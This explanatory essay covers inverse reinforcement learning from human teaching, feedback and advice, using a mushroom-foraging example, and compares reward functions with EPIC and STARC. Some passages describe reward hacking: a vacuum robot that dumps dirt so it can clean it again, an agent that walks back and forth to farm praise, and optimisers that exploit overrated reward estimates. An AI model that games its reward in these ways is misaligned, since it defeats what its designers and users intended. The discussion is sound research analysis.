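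Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner which goal was right. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took a path that made their destination clear early. Those showing a partner did so in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

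In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. The teachers walked over more of the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that nobody was teaching, still learned the rewards better from the teachers.

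Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, extended the model so that the teacher plans for both their own reward and the observer's beliefs. They also showed 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile task to other people, who had to judge which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstration came from a teacher, but only 1.14 times as high when observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the teachers did, and much less from observers knowing that they were being taught.

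An expert can easily show that tiles are safe by walking over them, but can't show that a mushroom is deadly by eating it. The expert can only avoid the mushroom, which is most convincing when the alternatives are unattractive. To warn about a tasty-looking poisonous mushroom, a teacher should therefore find a patch where everything else is obviously poor, and take one of the poor ones.

Teaching by example also has an advantage when teacher and learner perceive the world differently. *Show or Tell?* found that, in a teaching game, these differences harmed spoken explanations more than demonstrations, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

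### The game in which teaching pays

In Ho's model, the teacher wants to teach because the researchers gave it that goal. In cooperative IRL, the shared-payoff game proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's incentive to teach comes from the payoff itself. The two players see each other's actions, and the human does better if the robot understands the reward parameters, θ. The human can therefore gain overall by giving up some reward early on to teach the robot.

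In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies together. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total reward |
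|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | The human prefers staples, perhaps strongly | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| One of each | The human likes both about equally | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples and gains 0.02 in the first round, but loses 4.1 in the second. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot expects expert behaviour.

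They also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid by maximum entropy IRL, with 500 different sets of reward parameters. An expert demonstration went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. A teaching demonstration also visited other places with high rewards, so the robot learned more about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstrations led to less regret and better reward estimates, whether there were three features or ten. They worked best when the robot assumed that the human made some errors, but not too many. A robot that assumes no errors predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the human can't show it which one is right.

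The best pair of policies is hard to compute, because each player has to consider how the other will respond. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught and the robot interpreted the human's behaviour as teaching.

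However, the best solution assumes that the human and the robot could agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for real people. The shared payoff also matters, since a mushroom expert who doesn't care what happens to the forager has no reason to teach.

### Assuming teaching where there is none

A learner who knows the expert is teaching can draw stronger conclusions. In the patch with the spotted red, striped green and solid blue mushrooms, a literal forager assumes the expert is just eating, while a second forager assumes the expert is teaching with α = 4. The table shows the probability each forager assigns to A, the truth.

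| Expert takes | How often, if just eating | How often, if teaching | A's share, literal forager | A's share, forager who assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted red | 49% | 2% | 36% | 7% |
| Striped green | 49% | 98% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Solid blue | 2% | 0.1% | 17% | 0.1% |

If the expert is just eating and takes the spotted red mushroom, both foragers will lean towards the wrong hypothesis. But the one who assumes the expert is teaching will be 93 per cent sure of it, because a teacher who knew A was true would almost never pick that mushroom.

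Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game where both players have the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the order is:

1. The human teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The human teaches and the robot is literal.
3. The human doesn't teach and the robot is literal.
4. The human doesn't teach and the robot assumes teaching.

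The proof compares each pair with the next. The first beats the second because assuming teaching is the robot's best response to a teacher. The second beats the third because a teacher's choices work at least as well for a literal robot as those of someone who isn't teaching. The third beats the fourth because a literal interpretation is the robot's best response to someone who isn't teaching. In the mushroom patch, the forager gives the truth an average probability of 98, 96, 65 and 52 per cent in these four cases.

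The forager therefore has little to gain and more to lose from assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. Milli and Dragan checked this on the people from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, inferences were less accurate when the robot assumed teaching that wasn't happening than when it missed real teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

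One reason is that not everyone teaches the way the model predicts. The model described only 70 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since a robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot.

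Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences about the reward were no more accurate. They prove that, in general, a model can predict what people do for each reward function more accurately and still be worse at inferring the reward from what they do.

Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build literal robots and make them easier for people to teach. That seems a reasonable default, but the evidence is narrow. The 58 people who gave the coloured-tile demonstrations also appear to be the demonstrators in *Communication in Action*, so most of these findings about human teachers come from one small group and one simple game. The human observers in that paper did benefit slightly from knowing that a demonstration was meant to communicate, perhaps because people understand other people's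 teaching better than the robot's model did.

The theorem also compares average payoffs, without separating mistakes that lead to a missed meal from mistakes that lead to a death. In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, a person walks on a pavement beside some grass. A robot that assumes the person is teaching concludes too confidently that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. A forager who makes this kind of mistake misses some harmless mushrooms. They would be in much more danger if they took the expert's choice of one striped mushroom as a lesson that all striped mushrooms are safe.

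### What praise and scolding mean

People also teach by praising and scolding. The simplest way for an agent to learn from this is to count praise as a reward of +1 and scolding as −1, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. But Sumers and colleagues point out that people don't typically give feedback that works like this. Mark Ho and colleagues argued in 2019 that people use reward and punishment as messages to the learner. An agent that treats the message as the reward itself can therefore misinterpret it.

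Jeon and colleagues note that people praise or scold according to how well the learner did compared with what they expected. In their formula, praise stands for what the learner did, and scolding stands for what the person expected it to do. If the forager picks a mushroom worth R and the expert expected one worth R′, the chance of praise is

exp(βR)/(exp(βR) + exp(βR′)).

Suppose the forager picks a solid green mushroom when the expert expected them to pick the spotted green one beside it. The forager has a 73 per cent chance of being scolded, even though a solid green mushroom is worth +2. A forager who treated the scolding as a reward of −1 would start to avoid good mushrooms.

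Praise can be more dangerous. If a beginner who usually picks striped blue mushrooms picks a solid blue one instead, the expert may well praise the improvement. The chance of praise is again 73 per cent, but a solid blue mushroom is worth −2. A forager who counts the praise as +1 will learn to eat solid blue mushrooms.

Treating praise as reward can also lead an agent to repeat the same steps without finishing its task. If an expert praises every step towards a good patch and says nothing when the forager steps back, the forager can earn more praise by walking back and forth than by reaching the patch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar textbook example, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Potential shaping would prevent this, but a person would then have to scold each backward step about as much as they praised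 the forward one, and few people track their feedback that closely.

The formula avoids these errors only if the learner knows what the person expected. A scolded forager can't tell whether the mushroom they picked is poisonous or merely second best. They should ask which mushroom the expert would have taken, and whether the expert would rather eat this one than nothing.

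## Learning from instructions and descriptions

An expert can clarify in one sentence what a scolding leaves ambiguous. That sentence can be an instruction, such as "take the spotted green one", or a description, such as "blue ones are bad". Which helps more depends mainly on how many choices the forager will make after hearing it.

### What one sentence is worth

Suppose a forager who knows nothing hears one sentence and then goes alone into patches the expert hasn't seen. They always pick the mushroom that seems best, breaking ties at random. After an instruction, they take the named mushroom wherever it grows and pick at random elsewhere. After a description, they believe the stated value and still expect 0 from every other feature.

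- "Take the spotted green one." This mushroom grows in 28 of the 84 patches and earns 3 points in each, which makes 84. In the other 56 patches, the forager picks at random from the remaining eight kinds, whose rewards average −3/8, and loses 21. The total is 63, or 0.75 per patch.
- "Green is +2." There is something green in 64 patches. The patterns average out, so a green mushroom picked without regard to pattern earns 2 points on average, which makes 128. The other 20 patches hold only red and blue mushrooms, which average −1. The total is 108, or 1.29 per patch.
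- "Blue is −2." The forager can avoid blue in every patch but one. In those 83 patches, they pick at random among green and red mushrooms and average 1 point, and the all-blue patch costs them 2. The total is 81, or 0.96 per patch.

The maximum is 1.75 per patch, and "green is +2" earns the forager almost three quarters of that. "Spotted is +1" earns 0.64 per patch, and an instruction earns a quarter of the named mushroom's reward. The advantage of descriptions over instructions grows with the number of kinds of mushroom. With ten colours, ten patterns and ten sizes, a particular mushroom appears in 3 out of a thousand patches, while a particular colour appears in about 271.

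### How the speaker chooses

An expert who is standing beside the forager also has to think about the patch in front of them. Sumers and colleagues model a speaker who wants the listener to earn as much as possible over a horizon H, the number of choices the listener will make after the advice. The first choice is in a patch s that both can see, and the rest are in patches that neither has seen yet. If π(a|u, s) is the probability that the listener takes mushroom a after hearing utterance u, then

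U_present(u) = Σ π(a|u, s) R(a, w),

U(u) = (1/H) U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u),

where U_future(u) is the average of U_present(u) over all 84 patches. The speaker is noisily rational and chooses each utterance with probability

P(u|w, s, H) = exp(βU(u)) / Σ exp(βU(u′)).

Suppose the patch holds a spotted red, a solid red and a striped blue mushroom, and the listener is the forager from the last example. The table gives the expected total reward over the whole horizon.

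| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.93 | 6.79 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 1.46 | 3.39 | 9.18 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 0.62 | 3.19 | 10.90 |

If the forager will pick only one mushroom, the instruction is as good as anything the expert could say. If the forager will pick ten, the expert should talk about green mushrooms, even though the patch has none and the forager will probably do badly on the first pick. Sumers and colleagues simulated a speaker in a similar patch. As the number of picks grew, it also went from pointing out the spotted red mushroom to describing blue mushrooms and finally green ones.

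The tie at H = 1 depends on the patch being small. If there were two spotted mushrooms, the forager couldn't tell from "spotted is +1" which to take, but an instruction can always identify the best one. When Sumers and colleagues put more mushrooms in each patch, their speaker gave more instructions.

For a designer, H measures how much the agent will do unsupervised. An agent that checks in before every choice mostly needs to follow instructions, but one that works alone for long stretches should be able to learn from descriptions.

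The speaker in this model can say false things, and one who cares only about the listener's reward will exaggerate. This is because the listener is also noisily rational, with β = 3 in the paper. It chooses the spotted red mushroom 91 per cent of the time when told "spotted is +1", and more than 99 per cent of the time when told the false "spotted is +2".

### Working back from the sentence to the reward

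A literal listener takes words at face value. When it hears a description, it rules out every set of weights that contradicts the description. From an instruction, it learns only what to do with one of the nine mushrooms.

A pragmatic listener also asks why the speaker chose that utterance over the others. Sumers and colleagues borrow this idea from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical model of how people understand language. If Alice reports that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because in that case "all" would have been the more informative word. In the mushroom world, the listener inverts the speaker model with Bayes' rule:

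L(w|u, s) ∝ P(w) Σ P(H) P(u|w, s, H),

where the sum runs over the possible horizons. This is inverse reinforcement learning with sentences in place of picks. If the expert says "take the spotted red one" in the patch above, the pragmatic listener infers that spots are probably worth more than a solid cap, and can use that when choosing between two green mushrooms.

How far a learner should generalise from an instruction depends on the horizon the speaker had in mind. An expert who can only give instructions will name the best of the three mushrooms in this patch if they are thinking only about it, but the best of all nine kinds if they are thinking about many later patches. If the expert names a spotted red mushroom, a forager who wrongly assumes a long horizon will conclude that no kind is better, so red must be at least as good as green. In simulations for the shorter mushroom paper, Sumers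 and colleagues found that a pragmatic listener who assumes a longer horizon than the speaker intends does worse than a literal one.

The listener can avoid much of this by treating the speaker's horizon as unknown, as the formula does. Speakers tend to instruct when their horizon is short and describe when it is long, so the type of utterance is evidence of how widely it applies.

### What human guides said

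To find out whether people talk like this, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to play guides, who each advised 28 tourists, one at a time. An itinerary showed the patch the tourist was about to visit and how many unknown patches would follow: none, one or three, for horizons of 1, 2 and 4. The guide could look up the true value of every feature, and composed the advice from menus that offered nine instructions and sixteen descriptions. Guides never saw what the tourists picked. After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 99 guides and 2,772 utterances (1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions).

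The guides mostly gave instructions at horizon 1 and descriptions at horizons 2 and 4. They changed their choices much more between horizons 1 and 2 than between 2 and 4. So people seem to adjust to whether the tourist will have to manage alone, but less to how long the tourist will have to do so.

The researchers then gave each utterance to several simulated foragers and measured how well each forager would do in an average later patch. They also let the foragers continue learning by Thompson sampling for 25 picks. At each patch, a pragmatic forager drew at least a hundred possible sets of values from its beliefs and chose one, favouring those that fitted the advice.

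| Forager | Reward per future patch from the advice alone | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

One sentence from an unfamiliar guide reduced the best forager's loss by 2.72 points, more than a fifth of what it would have lost alone. That forager knew the guide's horizon. A real listener usually wouldn't, but a forager that inferred the horizon did nearly as well.

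The forager that inferred the horizon beat the literal forager by about 0.7 points, and the two that assumed a fixed horizon fell in between. This complicates Milli and Dragan's case for literal robots, which they based on demonstrations. The more cautious of the two fixed assumptions, H = 1, did worse, probably because many of the tourists had more patches to visit and their guides chose advice with those visits in mind.

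The literal forager did worse because it took the named mushroom whenever it could, even after its experience suggested something better. Spotted green was the best kind overall, but 57 per cent of the instructions named something else. These instructions were often good advice for the patch at hand, but the forager never stopped following them.

Compared with the literal reading, pragmatic reasoning added 0.42 points per future patch after an instruction but lost 0.07 after a description. It did worse on descriptions because speakers in the model exaggerate, so a listener who hears "spotted is +1" suspects that spots may be worth +2, whereas the actual guides almost always told the truth. Based on these averages, a forager that believed descriptions and reasoned pragmatically only about instructions would have earned about 0.97 points per future patch, more than any forager in the table.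 That rule would be better for a designer whose users are honest.

The experiment favoured language in several ways. Each tourist heard a single sentence and couldn't ask what it meant. The menus made clear what "striped" referred to, and none of the mushrooms was deadly. The attention checks removed people who misstated the value of a feature more than once in eight trials, so the results provide little evidence about careless or dishonest guides.

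### Warning about what nobody should touch

Being able to describe a mushroom that isn't there is especially valuable when the mushroom is deadly. Suppose a deadly mushroom grows in one patch in a thousand. A forager who learns by watching an expert would need to follow the expert through about 700 patches for an even chance of seeing them come across one, and would then see only that the expert left it alone. The expert can instead describe the mushroom at home, without anyone having to touch it.

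But a helpful speaker won't always give the warning. Suppose the deadly mushroom is worth −10,000 and an unwarned forager would take it a third of the time. Then a warning is worth about 3.3 points per future patch, far more than "green is +2". If the speaker considers only the current patch (a horizon of 1) and the mushroom isn't there, the warning is worth nothing. So a guide who expects to stay with the forager all day has no reason to mention the mushroom, and a forager who later wanders off alone won't have heard about it.

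Pragmatic listeners can also infer too much from what a speaker leaves out. In the simulations, a listener who hears "green is +2" concludes that no pattern is likely to be worth +2 or −2, since the speaker would probably have mentioned it. This is reasonable if the guide is well informed and has time for only one remark. But if the guide forgot or never knew that stripes are harmful, the forager still becomes more confident that they are harmless. The forager should therefore ask directly about anything unfamiliar before eating it, and not treat the guide's silence as evidence that it is safe.

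### Telling compared with showing

In the 2020 teaching game from *Show or Tell?*, a learner steered a robot for eight seconds at a time to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. After each round, a teacher who knew the values either typed a message or replayed the round while the learner watched. The mushroom experiment assumed that guide and tourist see the same colours and patterns, but in about half the pairs here, the teacher's screen showed each object's value without its colour or shape.

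| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

These are average scores over ten rounds. Learners with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes barely helped. Such teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round because the objects had moved.

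A 2023 follow-up, also called *Show or Tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. In its first experiment, with 208 pairs, the objects differed in colour, shape and fill. In the simplest condition, one feature decided whether an object was good. In harder ones, a combination of features did, so that, for example, filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. Language conveyed the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. A second experiment, with 284 pairs, confirmed that language lost its advantage when the teacher couldn't see the features, while demonstrations worked as well as before.

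This matters for poisons that depend on a combination of features. If green and stripes are harmless separately but deadly together, a forager who watches an expert will probably infer a simpler rule, while the expert can state the exact one in a few words. But stating the rule only works if both mean the same thing by "striped". An expert who recognises a mushroom by its smell can't describe it to a robot that has only a camera, but can still point at it. Pointing at the mushroom while naming it would give them a shared word to use later. The 2023 paper suggests that narrated demonstrations may work this way, but both papers tested words and demonstrations separately.

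Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score, so most of these demonstrators were simply playing well. The people who crossed the coloured tiles had gone out of their way to teach. A robot that assumed every demonstrator was teaching would have been right about the people who crossed the tiles but mostly wrong about the players in the second experiment. This is another reason for the robot to consider both that a demonstrator may be teaching and that they may just be playing well.

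### Advice alongside experience

Mushroom guides chose from a menu, whereas real advice comes in free text and is sometimes wrong. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a learner that reads such advice and weighs it against what happens to it. It plays simple video games in which coloured squares may be deadly, useful or harmless, and it starts without knowing the rules. For each candidate set of rules T, given its experience E and the advice L, it computes

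P(T|E, L) ∝ P(E|T) × P(L|T) × P(T).

The prior P(T) favours games with few rules. To estimate P(E|T), the learner replays its own moves in 20 simulations of T and counts how often the events it observed occur. To estimate P(L|T), it uses a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, to judge how likely a person who believed T would be to write this message. Since there are too many possible games to check them all, the learner keeps 20 candidates and repeatedly revises them one rule at a time, with suggestions from the language model.

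Advice affects the learner's beliefs only through the ratio of its probabilities under the candidate theories. Suppose the language model gives the message "avoid yellow" a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the writer believes yellow kills, and 1 in 100,000 if the writer believes it is harmless. The message then multiplies the odds that yellow kills by 100, which raises a learner's probability from 10 per cent to 92 per cent. If the learner later touches a yellow square and survives, P(E|T) will lower that probability again.

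The researchers tested the model and 120 people on ten games. Some played without advice, and others read a message from an earlier player. Advice from people cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. In four of the games, human and model players that had read a warning about a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often than those that hadn't. Advice helped least in games that depend on quick reactions. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent without advice completed no levels in ten lives.

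Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the forager's situation, because the players could die. But they had several lives, so they could survive finding out that a warning was missing or wrong. About 11 per cent of the messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, and both the person and the model that received it avoided green blocks for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times.

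A false warning is hard to correct by experience, because anyone who believes it avoids the experience that would refute it. In the mushroom world, a forager who wrongly believes spotted green mushrooms are deadly, but otherwise chooses perfectly, averages 0.96 per patch instead of 1.75. A forager who wrongly believes a deadly mushroom is safe is even worse off, and loses everything. It therefore makes sense to accept warnings more readily than assurances, and then to look for a second opinion on any warning that rules out a lot of good food.

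Colas and colleagues also passed advice down a chain of ten learners with two lives each. Performance improved in the eight games where the first learner hadn't already mastered the rules, with occasional setbacks in two of them. One of those games could be won in two ways, and a message that described only one of them kept later players from discovering the other. The researchers suggest that learners should consult several teachers or choose their teacher, so the biologists' question of whom to copy applies to advice too.

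### Training language models to learn from what people tell them

The learner in the video games used a language model only to interpret and suggest rules, but language models can also take advice themselves. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by when the words take effect. Words can define the task before the agent starts, guide the agent through a single attempt, or change the agent permanently through training.

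A description can define the task quite directly. In a system called Eureka, a language model turns a verbal description into code for a reward function, then revises the code using a summary of how training went. Tayal and colleagues note that such code has to run and reflect what the person meant. A computer can check only the first of these by itself.

Advice about a single attempt is easy to use but easily lost. If a user corrects an error in step 3 of a calculation, the model can fix that step, but the correction doesn't change the model, so it may make the same mistake in its next conversation. An agent can save corrections in a memory, but it then also saves any bad advice it receives.

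In a method from *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model answers, a judge gives the answer a score and a written comment, and the model tries again with the comment in view. Training uses both attempts, so that the model learns to write the better answer without the comment. *More Than a Score* (2026) points out that a comment, unlike a bare score, can explain what went wrong and how to fix it.

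In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to get better at taking advice in general. They turned mathematics problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model that had the correct answer. The student earned a reward if it reached a valid solution within four turns, and a larger reward if it got there sooner. It couldn't solve many of the problems alone, so it did better if it learned to use what the teacher told it.

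The skill carried over to situations outside the training. The student kept improving over conversations of up to ten turns. Training on mathematics also made it better at using feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. In another test, a simulated user revealed a mathematics problem one piece at a time. The original model solved 62.7 per cent of these problems, a model with ordinary single-answer training 63.7 per cent, and the model trained in conversation 69.9 per cent. All three solved at least 92 per cent when they got the whole problem at once, so most of the drop caused by receiving it in pieces remained.

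The student was slow to learn to ask questions from conversation training alone, so Cook and colleagues first trained it on example dialogues in which useful questions replaced wrong answers. On problems presented piece by piece, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification, and it made far fewer premature guesses.

The student's reward depends on a program that can check its answers, so the method doesn't carry over directly to learning what a robot's owner wants. The teacher also had the correct answer or the test results throughout, so the student had little reason to learn when to doubt the teacher. The student may have become better at accepting corrections but no better at noticing wrong ones, and the main experiments don't include a teacher who is mistaken about the answer.

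## Testing an inferred reward before relying on it

The forager's estimate of what each mushroom is worth may be wrong, whether they learned it from picks, answers or advice. Nobody has given them the true values, so they can test the estimate by comparing its predictions with what the expert does.

### Checking against the expert

The easiest test uses patches the forager has already recorded. The forager infers the rewards from most of the patches and predicts the expert's picks in the rest. They should hold back whole patches rather than single picks. With 500 picks from 84 patches, each patch came up about six times, so splitting the picks at random would put the same patches in both sets, and a forager who had only memorised the picks would pass. They should also judge the predicted probabilities, not just count correct guesses, because even someone with the true reward table can't always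 predict the pick. In the patch with a spotted red, a striped green and a solid blue mushroom, they would be right only about half the time for an expert with β = 1.

This test can reveal that the forager has watched too few picks or has failed to record something that matters to the expert, such as smell. It misses errors that leave the expert's picks unchanged, like a wrong zero point, and errors that affect both sets of patches. For example, if logs hid the spotted green mushrooms in every patch, a wrong reward function may still predict the held-back picks very well.

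A harder version tests new combinations of features. The forager sets aside all 28 patches that contain a striped green mushroom, infers the rewards from the other 56, and then predicts the expert's choices in the 28. Suppose green and stripes are deadly together. A forager who adds up the rewards for each feature would expect an expert with β = 1 to take the striped green mushroom 67 per cent of the time when the alternatives are spotted blue and solid red. Three refusals in a row would have a probability of only about 4 per cent if that prediction were right. The forager can repeat this test for each of the nine kinds. But with a thousand kinds, the expert will never have met some of them, and the test can't detect a deadly combination in a kind the expert hasn't met.

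To check the zero point, the forager needs patches where the expert was free to eat nothing. If the forager overrates every mushroom by 1 point, they would expect the expert to eat nothing 9 per cent of the time in a patch of spotted red, solid red and striped blue, when the true figure is 21 per cent. Over fifty such patches, the expert would eat nothing about ten times, while the forager would expect four or five, and that difference is usually large enough to notice. The test fails if the forager is wrong about what eating nothing is worth to the expert.

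*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such an error can spread. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, with "no treatment" as the zero point, two versions of the paper's method had similar average accuracy on an intermediate estimate, but one had four times the squared error on "no treatment". The squared error in its recovered rewards was also about four times as large, 18.6 compared with 4.8.

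The forager should then look for mushrooms on which the plausible reward functions disagree. After the two picks in the earlier example, the forager was still considering three reward functions, with their probabilities shown in brackets.

| | True table (74%) | Only colour matters (23%) | Only pattern matters (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted green | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Striped blue | −3 | −2 | −2 |
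| Striped green | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Spotted blue | −1 | −2 | +2 |

All three candidates agree that spotted green is good and striped blue is harmful. They disagree about striped green, so the forager should ask before eating it, even though its average estimate is positive (+1.14). This check misses any danger that no candidate includes, such as a deadly combination of features.

Designers often test an inferred reward more directly by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward function look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad one look good if it gets only the top choice right. A forager who correctly ranks spotted green first, but wrongly prefers striped blue to solid red, chooses correctly wherever spotted green grows,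 but starts eating striped blue once somebody has picked all the spotted green ones.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward function and can compare the inferred one with it, but the numerical difference between the two is a poor measure of how well the agent will choose. If the forager's estimates are all ten times too large, striped blue is off by 27 points, yet the forager still chooses correctly in every patch. If the true rewards were a hundredth of those in the table and the forager had every sign reversed, no estimate would be off by more than 0.06, yet the forager would always pick the worst mushroom. Potential shaping can also change the numbers a great deal without changing the best policy.

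Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such harmless differences.

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential shaping cancels out.
2. Choose a coverage distribution, which says how often each transition (a state, an action and the next state) counts in the comparison, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
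3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

If all nine mushrooms are on offer at once and nothing follows the pick, the first step subtracts the average reward. With each kind weighted equally, the colour hypothesis is 0.23 from the true table and the pattern hypothesis is 0.53 from it. This order makes sense because a forager who knows only the colours earns twice as much as one who knows only the patterns. A table that values every mushroom 4 points lower than the true table is at distance 0 from it. If eating nothing is a tenth option, worth 0 in both tables, that distance rises to 0.30, so a designer who leaves that option out won't notice a wrong zero point.

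EPIC also comes with a guarantee. An agent that follows the best policy for the inferred reward has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. If the forager will spend all day on a mushroom that makes up one ten-thousandth of the comparison, K is about 10,000 and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

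In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that ‖R‖ can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward, so the bound may allow the agent to lose everything it could have gained. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their outputs are inaccurate.

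STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that takes into account where actions lead. It removes shaping, and also differences that average out over an action's possible results. One way to do this is to replace each reward by

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The next steps are to divide each reward function by its overall size and measure the distance d between the results. If the inferred reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, then switching from 1 to 2 loses at most

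U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × d

in true reward, where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, on the loss from the worst such switch. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, whereas EPIC has no lower bound.

In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are less accurate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.9 when it should have been 0, while the estimate for exact opposites was 1.7. Such estimates can help rank reward functions, but they can't prove that one is safe.

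The bound also scales with the full range of returns. If a deadly mushroom is worth −10,000 points, 1 per cent of the range is about 100 points, as much as a perfect forager earns in 57 patches.

Outside simulations, nobody has the true reward function to compare an inferred reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption, because a false assumption could cause the same error in all of them.

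### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose that in one patch in a thousand, a tenth kind of mushroom, a gold one, replaces one of the three mushrooms. It is worth −10, but the forager's inferred reward for it is +4. The forager's other inferred rewards are exactly right. Averaged over the 3,000 mushrooms in a thousand patches, the error is only about 0.005 points.

This does little harm if the forager takes patches as they come, because they eat only one gold mushroom per thousand patches and lose about 11 points compared with the better of the other two. But if they can choose where to walk and know a glade where gold mushrooms grow in every patch, they will go there, because they expect 4 points per patch and nothing else is worth more than 3. They then lose 10 points per patch instead of gaining 1.75. The loss per patch is about a thousand times as large, although the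 average error in the original woods hasn't changed.

An optimiser tends to find such errors because it picks the highest estimate, and an estimate can be high because it is wrong. This happens even without one badly misjudged kind. If a thousand kinds are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the kind with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 3.2 on average.

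Gleave and colleagues built a reward function like this, called Mirage, for a simulated maze. It matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from a policy that moved at random, lower than for any of the rewards they had learned, and 0.00005 on an expert's data. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Only data from a mixture of the random and expert policies revealed the problem, giving a distance of 0.397, because it included routes that got past the wall and then strayed from the goal.

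Adversarial IRL had a similar problem in the same maze. The policies trained alongside its two learned rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained from scratch on those rewards scored −27 and −31. The rewards were apparently reasonable only for the steps the original policies took, so a designer who watched those policies would have thought the rewards were fine.

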